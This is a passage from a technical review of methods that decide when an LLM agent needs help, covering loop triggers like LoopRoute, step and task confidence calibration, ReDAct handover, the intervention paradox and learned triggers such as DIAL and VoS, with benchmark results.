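The drop from 31% to 24% could easily be chance. The instruction did increase the number of tasks solved, but Gumaan couldn't identify the reason. Deleting the failed call led to the most repetition, because it put the model back in the situation that had produced the mistake. A model that always picks the most likely token will then repeat the mistake. Choosing tokens with some randomness would make this less likely.

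Blocking exact repeats can prevent a trigger from detecting that an agent is stuck. In one run, the model made the same faulty attempt to write a file five times. With repeats blocked, it made the same faulty call with pieces of the error message added as an extra argument. A trigger that looks for identical calls would no longer fire, though the agent was just as stuck. A developer who blocks repeats should count the blocked attempts too.

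Gumaan's explanation may not apply to larger models. Chen and colleagues kept or deleted the record of the latest completed call in Qwen3 8B's histories. The model repeated that call in 3.3% of samples with the record and in 48.8% without it. Many of these calls had worked, so the test isn't quite the same as Gumaan's, but the record clearly discouraged repetition. Both studies suggest that deleting the record is a mistake.

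The same thing can happen by accident when a system summarizes old history to save space. Qwen3 8B looped in 57.3% of runs with summaries, up from 29.0% without them. A repetition trigger should keep its count outside the model's context so that summarizing can't erase it.

### LoopRoute

LoopRoute treats repetition as a reason to bring in a stronger model. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Going in Circles*, built it around Jev, a fast and cheap decision model that scores a list of possible actions and picks one without writing out any reasoning. Jev is good at simple choices and poor at planning. LoopRoute works as follows:

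1. The program describes the current state with facts such as the agent's location, what it is carrying and which actions are available. It leaves out the step number and the history, which change even when the agent is going in circles.
2. Jev proposes an action.
3. If the count for that action in that state is below two, the program carries out the action and adds one to the count.
4. If the count has reached two, the program discards the proposal. A language model chooses the next two actions, and sees the result of the first before choosing the second.
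5. Control returns to Jev, with the full history. A later loop triggers another handover.

One household task was to put a cool tomato in the microwave. Jev put a tomato in without cooling it, then kept examining, opening and closing the microwave. At step 27, it proposed to examine the closed microwave for a third time. LoopRoute intervened, and the language model opened the microwave and took the tomato out. Jev then took over again and finished the task at step 34. Without help, it reached the 100-step limit.

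Yu and colleagues tested LoopRoute on 134 household tasks (ALFWorld), 100 navigation tasks (MapReader) and 100 cooking games (TextWorld). All three are text-based simulations. The last two rows are averages over seven language models:

| Method | ALFWorld | MapReader | Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | 77.6% | 39.0% | 54.0% |
| Jev, taking its next-best action instead of a third repeat | 88.8% | 62.0% | 66.0% |
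| LoopRoute | 98.6% | 99.1% | 84.1% |
| Language model throughout | 98.8% | 99.7% | 94.3% |

On the first two benchmarks, LoopRoute did nearly as well as the language models alone and reduced the average cost per task by 71% and 31%. The second row shows that avoiding repeats also helped without any language model. On MapReader, however, this simpler method solved far fewer tasks than LoopRoute even though it repeated itself less, so trying a different action wasn't enough to get Jev unstuck unless that action was also better.

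Repetition was a strong sign of failure for Jev. Across the three benchmarks, Jev working alone took the same action in the same state at least three times in 135 of its 137 failed runs and in only 24 of its 197 successful ones. The AUROC was about 0.93, much higher than for Qwen3 8B. But 134 of the failures were loops that lasted until the step limit, which are easy for a loop detector to catch. The same detector would miss an agent that finishes its work but gets it wrong.

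The benefit also depends on the fast model being reasonably capable. Laya, another decision model, solved no MapReader tasks alone and 88% with LoopRoute, but the language model still had to handle 1,763 requests. Working alone, the language model solved 98% of the tasks with slightly fewer requests (1,740).

LoopRoute needs no training, but someone has to define what counts as the same state. Yu and colleagues wrote a separate state description for each benchmark. In the household tasks, they also restarted the counts whenever the agent discovered something new. These choices are fairly easy in a text game with a short list of rooms and objects, but probably harder on a live website or in a large codebase.

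### Timing and length of the help

LoopRoute might do well simply because a strong model takes some of the actions. To check, Yu and colleagues compared it with a version that called the language model at random moments:

| Benchmark | Method | Tasks solved | Language-model actions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| MapReader | LoopRoute | 99% | 4.50 |
| MapReader | Random help | 74% | 4.63 |
| Cooking | LoopRoute | 86% | 4.20 |
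| Cooking | Random help | 75% | 4.21 |

LoopRoute solved many more tasks than an agent given almost the same amount of help at random times. On ALFWorld, the researchers couldn't match the amounts of help closely, and the difference in success was small. LoopRoute also gave help for two actions at a time, while random help came one action at a time, so timing was not the only difference.

A separate test suggests that timing mattered more. Yu and colleagues varied the trigger and the length of the handover on 60 other tasks, 20 from each benchmark:

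| Trigger | Actions per handover | Tasks solved (of 60) | Language-model requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second attempt at an action in the same state | 2 | 53 | 1,006 |
| Third attempt | 1 | 52 | 899 |
| Third attempt | 2 | 53 | 833 |
| Third attempt | 3 | 50 | 910 |
| Fourth attempt | 2 | 47 | 975 |

The agent solved only one task fewer with single-action handovers than with two-action handovers, so pairing actions probably explains little of the advantage over random help. When it waited until the fourth attempt instead of the third, it solved six fewer tasks and used more requests. A stricter trigger therefore doesn't necessarily save money, because an agent that gets help late may need more of it. Most of these differences are only a few tasks, each setting was run once, and other agents may need different settings.

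### A direct comparison with confidence

Yu and colleagues also tested whether a confidence score would improve LoopRoute. On the 134 ALFWorld tasks, they added a rule that called the language model whenever Jev's confidence was below 0.15, even if Jev had not repeated itself. The agent solved 127 tasks with or without the extra rule, but requests to the language model rose from 230 to 399.

This is only weak evidence against confidence triggers. Jev's confidence score was not calibrated, and the researchers tried only one threshold. They tested confidence only in combination with the repetition rule, although other systems hand over to a stronger model based on confidence alone. There was also little room for improvement, because the language model solved only 126 of these tasks when it took every action. The cooking games would have been a better test, since LoopRoute fell well short of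 the language model there.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Repetition appears only after an agent has started to fail. In the microwave example the delay cost a few steps, because the agent could still take the tomato out and cool it. In the cooking games, one wrong action can destroy an ingredient that the recipe needs, and no later help can bring it back. The outcomes of 100 games, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the language model, show the effect:

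| Method | Won | Lost after an irreversible action | Reached the step limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | 54 | 3 | 43 |
| Jev, taking its next-best action instead of a third repeat | 66 | 13 | 21 |
| LoopRoute | 83 | 11 | 2 |
| Language model throughout | 92 | 6 | 0 |

LoopRoute nearly eliminated the games that ran out of steps, but losses from irreversible actions rose from 3 to 11. Jev alone probably got stuck in many games before it could make an irreversible mistake.

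Using a stronger language model as the helper didn't solve this problem. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash each won all 100 games when they took every action, but only 83 as the helper in LoopRoute. In all 17 games that each failed to win, Jev had made an irreversible mistake before the trigger gave the helper control. The helper could have prevented these losses if it had taken over earlier.

Yu and colleagues suggest adding checks before irreversible actions. A developer could list the actions that an agent can't undo, such as deleting a file without a backup, and require help before each one. Unlike a repetition trigger, this rule can fire the first time the agent attempts one of them.

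## Does confidence stay informative over a task of many steps?

A confidence score could in principle warn of a mistake before the agent makes it, which a repetition trigger can't do. But on long tasks, an agent's stated confidence that it will succeed is often little better than a guess until near the end. Confidence in the next action is more useful, and even a moderately accurate score can help determine when a stronger model should take over.

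Suppose the research assistant is writing a market report, and its first search returns a different company with the same name as the competitor. Later searches for that company's revenue, products and staff will return consistent results, so the assistant may become more confident as the report gets worse. *Thesis Proposal* (Mao, 2026) describes the same mechanism, in which a confidently wrong action produces a misleading result that can inflate confidence at the next step. Tool results also come without token probabilities, so the assistant can't use its own scores to detect that a web page is out of date. A score for the finished report comes after the assistant has used up its searches and sent any emails the job required.

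### Why calibrated steps do not make a calibrated task

Suppose a task has ten steps and succeeds only if every step does. Each step succeeds 90% of the time, and the agent reports 90% confidence at every step, so its step confidence is perfectly calibrated. The task's success rate still depends on how the errors are distributed across runs. If errors are independent, the rate is 0.9^10, or about 35%. If each run goes wrong at every step or at none, it is 90%. If no run contains more than one error, the ten 10% risks add up to 100% and the task always fails.

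Lin and colleagues prove that calibrated steps don't guarantee a calibrated task, and show which probabilities a developer can safely multiply:

P(task succeeds) = q₁ × q₂ × … × q_T

Here q_t is the chance that step t succeeds if all earlier steps did. Calibrated step confidence only has to match p_t on average, where p_t is the success rate of step t over all runs, including those that have already gone wrong. The difference is

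q_t − p_t = ρ_t √(p_t(1 − p_t)) √((1 − R)/R)

where R is the chance that every step before t succeeds, and ρ_t is the correlation between success at step t and an error-free run up to that point. With p_t = 0.9 and a weak correlation of 0.1, the difference is 0.01 when R is 0.9 and 0.04 when R is 0.35. The same correlation therefore matters more later in a task, when error-free runs are rarer.

If errors lead to more errors, ρ_t is positive and multiplying the average success rates gives too low an estimate of the chance that every step succeeds. In ALFWorld, the simulated household, Lin and colleagues found a 62% chance of taking 20 steps in a row without moving further from the goal, while the product of the individual rates was 49%. Overconfidence at each step can instead make the estimate too high. On chains of four separate questions, calibration errors of 0.16 to 0.20 per question grew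 to between 0.36 and 0.53 when researchers multiplied the model's stated confidences.

The formula assumes that no later step can repair an error, but agents often retry. Comparing confidence directly with the final outcome avoids this assumption.

### Confidence at checkpoints

Lin and colleagues had agents state their chance of eventual success at every step. Each statement is a checkpoint, and every checkpoint in a run is compared with that run's final outcome. The researchers' metric, trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error, is the ECE of all the checkpoints pooled.

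Two models answered 300 HotpotQA questions with a limit of six steps, and two others worked in ALFWorld with a limit of 50. The table shows stated confidence minus the actual success rate, in percentage points:

| Model and task | Tasks solved | Gap at early steps | Gap at late steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, HotpotQA | 65.7% | −9.6 | +28.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 71.7% | +24.5 | +60.8 |
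| Qwen3.5 9B, ALFWorld | 51.4% | −11.7 | +42.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ALFWorld | 31.7% | +30.1 | +83.2 |

All four models were overconfident at late steps, although Gemini's late figure comes from only 13 checkpoints. A pooled average can hide this overconfidence. Qwen2.5 32B, for example, had a pooled calibration error of 0.125, but it was underconfident by 17 points at the first step and overconfident by 32 points at the sixth. Fitting one correction curve to all checkpoints reduced the pooled error to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged. Developers should therefore check calibration separately for early and late steps.

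The late gap is partly due to easy tasks finishing early. In Qwen3.5 9B's runs, the easiest type of task averaged 16 steps with a 97% success rate, while the hardest averaged 46 steps with a 14% success rate. An agent still working at step 45 is probably failing, but the agents' stated confidence did not fall enough to reflect this.

Lin and colleagues therefore compared stated confidence with a baseline that uses only the step number. In ALFWorld, the baseline had an AUROC of 0.76 on Qwen3.5 9B's runs, compared with 0.53 for the model's stated confidence. For Llama, the figures were 0.77 and 0.29, so its confidence tended to be higher in runs that failed. The step number was much less useful on HotpotQA, where most runs lasted about three steps. There, Gemini's confidence clearly beat the baseline, and Qwen2.5 32B's was about as good as the baseline (0.59 against 0.56).

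The baseline's high AUROC makes it look more useful for a trigger than it is. The baseline gives every run at step 20 the same score, so it can't show which of two agents at that step needs help. Its AUROC is high because of comparisons between early steps of successful runs and late steps of failed ones.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) separates these comparisons. Training a 7-billion-parameter model to match its confidence to the final outcome raised the AUROC of that confidence from near 0.5 to between 0.68 and 0.85 in three simulated environments. Step number and output length alone predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.86. After controlling for both, the trained confidence still had an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.81, so training did add information. In live runs, the trained agent's confidence at the first step could predict which tasks it would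 fail. It was worse at distinguishing successful from failed attempts at the same task, which a trigger must do partway through.

Low confidence is also a poor guide to where runs first go wrong. In ALFWorld runs with at least one wrong step, the first came about a third of the way through for Qwen3.5 9B and a fifth of the way through for Llama. Both models were, on average, about 85% confident in that step. In roughly 60% of these runs, the agent later got as close to the goal as it had been before the error, but at most 10% of the runs succeeded. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the steps spent recovering from the error. However, harder tasks may cause both more errors and more failures, so the first error did not necessarily cause the run to fail.

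### Larger models and other kinds of task

The long runs in that study all used small models. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models with 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters on research questions, allowing up to 80 tool calls. Confidence stated at the final step had an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, no signal averaged above 0.60, and combining several signals didn't help.

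They explain this by agents' frequent changes of direction. On BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online, agents dropped one line of search for another about 8.5 times per run. Early confidence often applied to a plan that the agent later abandoned. On coding tasks in a command line, where early commands leave lasting changes, agents changed direction less often. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.78 halfway through those tasks for the three models tested.

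Confidence isn't always informative on coding tasks, though. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 100 long programming tasks to three models that were among the best at the start of 2026. A second agent built on the same model judged the unfinished work. Halfway through, the AUROC of its judgments was 0.51 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.52 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.64 for Gemini 3 Pro.

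Claude's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, when its actual success rate was 27%. So not every model is overconfident late in a task. But this drop was no better as a warning of failure, because Claude's confidence fell more in successful runs (46 points) than in failed ones (38 points).

### ReDAct

A trigger doesn't have to predict the outcome of the whole task. The system that Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026) introduced in *ReDAct* scores only the next action and hands uncertain ones to a larger model:

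1. The small model reasons about the situation.
2. In a separate call, it picks one action from a list of available commands.
3. The program computes an uncertainty score from the probabilities of the action's tokens.
4. If the score is below the threshold, the program carries out the action. Otherwise, the large model reasons from scratch and chooses the action instead.
5. The small model resumes control at the next step.

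To choose what to score, Piatrashyn and colleagues ran Qwen3 80B on 100 ALFWorld tasks and had GPT-5.2 judge each of the 2,411 steps. It labeled 856 (36%) as wrong. Three scores computed from the action's tokens had AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.71, while the same scores computed from the reasoning had AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.68. Semantic entropy and other methods that sample several actions had AUROCs of 0.55 to 0.67 and required more computation.

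The action was probably easier to score because the model had to copy one command exactly, which leaves little room for uncertainty about wording. GPT-5.2, which produced the labels, was told to mark pointless repetition as wrong, so the scores may partly detect loops.

Piatrashyn and colleagues chose the threshold to meet a target of about five actions handed over per run. They tried each score observed in the same 100 runs as a threshold and kept the one that would come closest to that target. This requires no calls to the large model, but it doesn't account for how the large model's help changes later steps. With GPT-5.2 as the helper, the system actually handed over 3.6 actions per run.

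These are the results on 400 ALFWorld tasks, with perplexity as the score:

| Method | Tasks solved | Actions by GPT-5.2 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 80B alone | 68.3% | 0 | $9.22 |
| Random handover | 77.0% | 1,487 | $14.15 |
| ReDAct | 80.8% | 1,447 | $16.25 |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 78.3% | 9,898 | $45.21 |

ReDAct matched GPT-5.2 alone with about 15% as many GPT-5.2 actions and at 36% of the cost. With Qwen3 480B as the large model, it solved 79.0% of tasks, compared with 79.3% for the large model alone. It fell short of the larger model in MiniGrid, a simple grid-world game, where Qwen3 80B with help from GPT-5.2 won 95% of games and GPT-5.2 alone won 99%.

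Most of the improvement came from access to a stronger model, since random handover alone gained 8.7 of ReDAct's 12.5 points in the table. The remaining 3.8 points could be chance in this one comparison, but ReDAct beat random handover in every combination of models and environments tested.

In ALFWorld, ReDAct's handovers came mostly late in the run, as the small model ran into more difficulty. Late calls use more tokens because the large model has to read a longer history. The timing could also mean that the score partly rises with the number of steps taken, whatever the difficulty. Random handover was equally likely at every step, so comparing ReDAct with it doesn't show how well a simple rule such as "hand over more often after step 20" would have done.

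### Why weak calibration and useful handover are compatible

ReDAct sets its threshold from a budget, so its scores only have to rank actions well and don't need to be probabilities. Calibration would matter if the developer computed the threshold from costs instead, or told a user that the task had an 80% chance of succeeding.

The score is also easier to get right than the checkpoint forecasts, because it covers only whether one action is wrong, while the outcome of the whole task also depends on later errors, recoveries and changes of plan. An agent can therefore have a useful score for its next action and still be badly wrong about its chance of finishing the task.

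Even a ranking that is far from perfect can be useful. Suppose the scores of right and wrong actions follow two bell curves of equal width, with an AUROC of 0.68. If 36% of actions are wrong and the system hands the most uncertain 15% to the large model, about 60% of those handed over will be wrong. That is only a quarter of all wrong actions, but in ALFWorld the agent can usually try again, and one good action may be enough for it to make progress. The false triggers cost money but rarely do much harm, because the large model will usually choose a reasonable action too.

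Confidence must rank decisions well enough to be useful for choosing which ones to hand over. *System Switch* (2026) tested handover from several fast models to a slower reasoning model on 600 single decisions. Compared with random handover, handing over the least confident decisions raised accuracy by 15 percentage points when the fast model's confidence had an AUROC of 0.89, by 5 points at 0.77, and not at all at about 0.60. Many of the mid-task forecasts above had an AUROC no higher than 0.60, so a trigger based on them might do no better than calling for help at random.

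The helper also has to be better than the agent. When *System Switch* paired a well-trained fast model with a weaker reasoner, handing over to the reasoner never raised accuracy above that of the fast model alone. Even with a strong helper, the most uncertain step may not be the one where help is most useful. *Think Short, Defer Smart, Act, and Repeat* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) reports that long reasoning can make a small model so confident in its action that ReDAct's trigger does not fire.

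## Does help improve the result when failure looks likely?

Help often doesn't improve the result, even when failure is predicted accurately, because it can disrupt more runs that were going to succeed than it rescues from failure. In *The Intervention Paradox*, later retitled *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) combined the two effects in a formula whose values a developer can estimate from a small trial.

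### Recovery, disruption and the break-even point

Suppose an agent attempts the same N tasks with and without help, and let

- p be the share of tasks it fails alone
- r be the recovery rate, the share of those failures that become successes with help
- d be the disruption rate, the share of its successes that become failures with help

The agent fails pN tasks alone, and help turns prN of them into successes. It solves (1 − p)N tasks alone, and help turns (1 − p)dN of those into failures. Subtracting the losses from the gains and dividing by N gives

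change in success rate = p·r − (1 − p)·d

The change is positive when

p > d / (r + d)

The right-hand side is the break-even failure rate. If help is as likely to disrupt a success as to recover a failure, the break-even rate is 50%, so help improves the overall success rate only for an agent that fails more than half its tasks. The formula leaves out the resources that help uses, which would raise the break-even rate.

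Vasudev and colleagues ran a pilot on 50 household tasks from ALFWorld with Qwen3 8B as the agent. It failed 89% of the time alone. Help recovered about 12% of the failures and disrupted about 56% of the successes, so the break-even rate was 0.56 / (0.12 + 0.56), or 82%. The agent's failure rate was above that, and the expected gain was

0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 = 0.107 − 0.062 = 0.045

In 100 tasks, help would rescue about 11 and ruin about 6.

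Help also raised the success rate in the full test on 202 tasks, from 5.8% to between 6.9% and 8.6%, depending on the version of the help. At the full test's failure rate of 94%, the pilot's values of r and d imply a gain of 8 percentage points, but the best version gained only 2.8.

The pilot's estimate of d rested on a small sample, because an agent that solves 11% of 50 tasks solves only five or six per pass. The predicted gain was also sensitive to r. If r had been 7% instead of 12%, the break-even rate would have been 89%, and the pilot's estimates would have implied no gain.

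Agents' results also vary from run to run. An agent that solves a hard task by luck will probably fail the next time, with or without help, and the trial will record that failure as a disruption. Some recoveries are luck too. This doesn't bias the overall change in success, but it makes both r and d too high, which can mislead a developer who applies them to tasks with a different failure rate. Running the pilot tasks twice without help would show how many of the changes are due to chance.

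### An accurate critic that made agents worse

The trigger in this study was a small critic model (0.6 billion parameters) that read the run so far and estimated the probability of failure. Its AUROC on held-out tasks was 0.94. When its estimate exceeded 0.6, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning that the action might lead to failure. The system could intervene up to three times per task.

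The researchers tested both kinds of help with and without calibrating the critic, which makes four versions. These are the success rates on HotpotQA:

| Agent | No help | Best version | Worst version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | 49.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% | 34.7% |

No version improved any agent, and even the best one lowered MiniMax-M2.1's score by about 26 points. On GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, it lowered the same agent's score by 30 points.

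The damage came from interrupting agents that already had the right answer. Every disruption on HotpotQA occurred on a question that the agent had answered correctly within two steps when left alone. In one case, Qwen3 8B immediately had the right answer when asked which "Roseanne" star is in *Scream 2*. The critic intervened, the agent started searching, and the search triggered another intervention. The run ended after 18 steps with no answer. With the critic on, the share of MiniMax's runs that ended without an answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

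A high AUROC didn't prevent this, because AUROC doesn't measure how often the trigger fires or what the agent does next. MiniMax received about 2.7 of a possible three interventions per question, although it could answer 64% of the questions alone. Many of those interventions must have been false triggers, so the threshold was probably part of the problem.

Vasudev and colleagues also replaced the critic with simpler triggers, using Qwen3 8B and the version of help that undoes the last action:

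| Trigger | Correct on HotpotQA |
|---|---|
| Never intervene | 57.0% |
| Critic's estimate above 0.7 | 54.0% |
| Only after step 5 | 53.0% |
| Critic's estimate above 0.6 | 51.0% |
| Random steps, as often as the critic | 49.0% |
| Random 20% of steps | 48.3% |
| Random 50% of steps | 41.7% |

The critic did only two points better than random intervention at the same rate, and raising its threshold made it do about as well as a rule that waits until step 5. These differences could be due to chance, since the critic with a threshold of 0.6 scored 54.7% in the main experiment and 51.0% here. Every trigger did worse than leaving the agent alone, which is a clearer result.

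The waiting rule doesn't carry over to tasks that the agent usually fails. On ALFWorld, undoing actions only late in the run gave a success rate of 4.3%, compared with 5.8% for no help and 6.9% to 7.9% for undoing actions at any step. Waiting avoids disrupting runs that would succeed early, but an agent that usually fails has few such runs and loses chances to recover while it waits.

Better prediction would have helped only a little. A perfect predictor would never interrupt a successful run, so d would be 0 and the gain would be p·r, which the researchers estimated at 4 to 8 points on HotpotQA. Running each task twice and always keeping the better result would gain more, 7 to 11 points. For Qwen3 8B, these figures imply that the intervention rescued about 18% of failures, while a second run from scratch would rescue about 26%.

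### The same risk can call for opposite actions

A trigger could learn to predict what help would achieve instead of predicting failure. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Calibration Is Not Control*, using two agents of 7 and 8 billion parameters on ALFWorld. They replayed runs up to a chosen point and tried three options from there: let the agent continue, hand the task to an expert planning program, or quit. Success scored 1 point, failure −1 and quitting 0, with 0.05 deducted for a handoff and 0.01 for each step.

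A learned failure score predicted failure reasonably well, with an AUROC of 0.74. But when the score was above 0.7, handing over was the best option in 46% of cases and quitting was best in 48%. Quitting was best when even the expert would fail, for example because too few steps remained. The two groups had overlapping scores, so no threshold could separate them. Platt scaling cut the calibration error of the agents' stated confidence from 0.463 to 0.006, but didn't improve the decisions based on it.

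Zhang and colleagues then trained one type of model on the same 26 features several times, changing only what it had to predict. They measured regret, the average number of points lost compared with the best option in hindsight:

| What the model learned to predict | Regret |
|---|---|
| Whether the agent would fail | 0.51 |
| Expected points if the agent continued | 0.45 |
| Expected points if the expert took over | 0.09 |
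| Both expected values | 0.07 |

This is the cleanest evidence that a trigger should learn the value of help, because nothing else about the trigger changed in the first three rows. The expert was unrealistically good, however, since it planned with the simulator's own knowledge. The researchers therefore also tested a handoff to GPT-5.4 on 300 new tasks:

| Policy | Handed over | Succeeded | Average points |
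|---|---|---|---|
| Agent always continues | 0% | 24% | −0.72 |
| Hand over every task | 100% | 40% | −0.39 |
| Trigger trained on failure | 48% | 37% | −0.15 |
| Trigger trained on results of each option | 35% | 45% | +0.02 |

The last trigger called GPT-5.4 less often and solved more tasks. Its average score was still only slightly above the −0.01 from quitting every task after one step. Both triggers could also end a task early, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain in points came from quitting at better moments.

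The advantage was small when the help was weak. On grade-school math problems and HotpotQA, the help was the same model checking its answer with a calculation or a retrieval query. Training on results instead of failures reduced regret by 0.03 on the math problems and 0.02 on HotpotQA, and the HotpotQA reduction could be due to chance.

Collecting the training data requires running each task more than once from the same point, which took about twice as long as letting the agent continue alone. In a separate test with four options, doing only a quarter of the extra runs, chosen where the model was least certain, kept 92% of the benefit.

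### DIAL: when uncertainty points the wrong way

Uncertainty can be a misleading guide to the value of help. In *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that could pause for extra computation before acting. On most tasks, the system used the pause to try each of five candidate actions for a few steps in copies of the environment, then chose the one with the best average reward.

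They then measured the rank correlation between the entropy of the agent's next token and the benefit of this extra computation. A positive value means that computation tends to help more when entropy is high:

| Task | Qwen3 4B | Phi-3.5 mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (checking factual claims) | −0.119 | −0.156 | +0.428 |
| HotpotQA (multi-step questions) | −0.327 | +0.184 | −0.346 |
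| APPS (programming) | +0.317 | −0.024 | −0.249 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | +0.133 | +0.335 | +0.287 |

On FEVER, asking for help when entropy is high would tend to be well timed with Llama and badly timed with Phi. The correlation had the same sign for all three models only on WebShop. On two other tasks, both games, most of the correlations were close to zero.

Li and colleagues explain the reversals with two kinds of uncertain state. In a *decision-difficult* state, the agent has several workable options, such as different ways to write a program. Trying them can reveal the best one, so extra computation helps more as entropy rises. In an *intervention-unsuitable* state, the agent lacks a sound basis for any choice, perhaps because evidence is missing or misleading. Looking ahead relies on the same faulty basis, so it helps less as entropy rises.

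Suppose that the benefit rises with entropy at a rate β in decision-difficult states and falls at a rate α in unsuitable ones. If a share q of states are unsuitable, the overall relationship is roughly

β − (α + β)q

When α and β are equal, the sign changes when half the states are unsuitable. The share of unsuitable states depends on both the model and the task, because one model may have to guess about a claim that another can check from memory.

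A direct test only partly supported this explanation. Giving Qwen3 4B the key evidence for HotpotQA questions at the start raised the correlation from −0.04 to +0.31, as expected. Restricting the available evidence should have lowered the correlation, but it rose to +0.12. The sign changes in the table are measured results and don't depend on this explanation.

The researchers' own trigger, DIAL (Direction-Informed Adaptive Learning), learns which way each signal points for one model on one task:

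1. **Random exploration.** During 50 practice runs, the equivalent of a coin flip decides at each step whether to use extra computation. When it does, the system compares the action chosen that way with the agent's original action, starting both from the same state.
2. **Features.** The system describes each state by its step number, entropy, amount of evidence found, number of available actions and whether the agent is about to finish. A language model proposes five more features for the task.
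3. **Learned gate.** A logistic regression estimates the probability that extra computation will help, and drops features that don't improve the estimate. DIAL uses the computation when the probability is above 50%.

The exploration has to be random because a system that explored only in uncertain states would have no data on whether computation works better in confident ones. With random exploration, the regression can give entropy a positive weight for one model and a negative weight for another.

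DIAL had the highest success rate in 16 of 18 combinations of task and model, compared with six methods that use a fixed rule or budget. Li and colleagues reversed the signs of the learned weights to test how much their direction matters. With Qwen3 4B, the success rate on FEVER fell from 49.8% to 13.0%, below the 37.0% it achieved without extra computation. On HotpotQA it fell from 95.2% to 58.2%, which was above the 49.0% without extra computation. On three of the six tasks, the reversal lowered the success rate by less than 3 percentage points.

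Learning the direction doesn't guarantee an improvement. On Plancraft, a crafting game in which extra computation usually did harm, Qwen3 4B succeeded 29.8% of the time without it and 23.3% with DIAL. On programming tasks, the model succeeded 73.0% of the time with DIAL and 79.5% when it always used extra computation. DIAL did use fewer tokens on those tasks, 2.6 times as many as the unaided agent, compared with 3.65 times when the model always used extra computation.

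The system also had unusually good information to guide the extra computation, because it ranked actions by the environment's reward or by test results. An assistant halfway through writing a market report has no such score.

### Detecting a failing run and finding the right step

A trigger for a long task has to decide whether to help and at which step. In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of help at every step, including steps that no trigger would have chosen. Their agents, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6 35B, attempted 932 tasks each in ALFWorld, WebShop and AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated apps.

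The researchers restarted each of the 1,864 runs from every step except the last, gave one form of help, and let the agent finish. Comparing about 82,000 continuations with the original results produced what they call a stepwise outcome table. The four forms of help were:

- **Reflection:** the agent's own model reviews its progress toward the goal.
- **Critic:** a second agent checks the work in a copy of the environment and proposes a corrected next step.
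- **Stronger model:** DeepSeek V4 Flash chooses the next action.
- **Memory-based guidance:** the agent's own model reads notes about mistakes on earlier tasks, diagnoses the current problem and suggests what to do next. The notes stay in the context for the rest of the run.

They also computed 14 uncertainty measures at every step, including perplexity, several kinds of entropy and P(True). Together, the measures could identify failed AppWorld runs with an AUROC of up to 0.73 for Gemma and 0.71 for Qwen.

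The measures that best detected failed runs were poor at locating the steps where help worked. P(True) was the most consistent at locating those steps, although it was among the weakest failure detectors for Gemma and did worse than chance for Qwen (AUROC 0.44). Even P(True)'s ranking of a run's steps correlated only weakly with the benefit of memory-based guidance at each step (median rank correlation 0.15).

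A score can detect failure if its average differs between failed and successful runs, but to locate the step where help would be useful, it has to rise and fall within a single run. Suppose an uncertainty score is 0.8 at every step of failing runs and 0.3 at every step of successful ones. It separates the runs perfectly, but it can't be used to choose between helping at step 4 and step 12 of a failing run, because it is the same at both.

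Help can do the most good before the agent's first mistake. In AppWorld runs that help could rescue, help worked best in the middle of the run, while the first error, as judged in hindsight, came in the last third. One possible reason is that the agent had already settled on a bad approach before it took a step that looked wrong.

The best step at which to get help also depends on the kind of help. When the steps within a failed run were ranked by how much they benefited from each form of help, the rankings for different forms had correlations of only 0.02 to 0.19. A trigger that is well timed for consulting a stronger model may therefore be poorly timed for consulting a critic.

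### Harm budgets and the Value of Steering monitor

Li and colleagues used the outcome table to train a trigger called VoS (Value of Steering). It uses all 14 measures and the step number to predict how much memory-based guidance at the current step would change the final score. During a run, VoS gives help at the first step where the predicted gain reaches a threshold. It can also wait until the run ends and go back to the step with the highest predicted gain, but only if the environment can undo everything that happened since.

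The threshold depends on a harm budget, which is the largest share of successful runs that the trigger should interrupt. Suppose the budget is 10% and the developer has 100 successful training runs. For each run, the developer records the highest gain that VoS predicted at any step, because a single step above the threshold triggers help. The developer then sets the threshold so that only ten of those 100 values exceed it. The researchers tried budgets of 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% and kept the one with the best score on the training runs.

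This budget limits the disruption term in the formula from *The Intervention Paradox*. Gemma completes 69 of every 100 AppWorld tasks without help. Help at a random step reduced the completion rate of those successful runs by up to 14 percentage points. At the maximum, helping every run would lose about ten of the 69 successes, while a 10% budget would interrupt about seven of them and lose about one. VoS may exceed the budget if new tasks differ from the training tasks.

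The table compares VoS with the best of five earlier triggers when all of them act during the run. The figures are success rates, except on WebShop, where they are average scores out of 100:

| Task and agent | No help | Best earlier trigger | VoS |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, Gemma | 69.0 | 71.2 | 73.6 |
| AppWorld, Qwen | 65.5 | 65.3 | 66.6 |
| ALFWorld, Gemma | 74.5 | 82.0 | 82.6 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen | 52.5 | 70.1 | 71.1 |
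| WebShop, Gemma | 66.7 | 70.1 | 72.6 |
| WebShop, Qwen | 62.5 | 66.0 | 65.6 |

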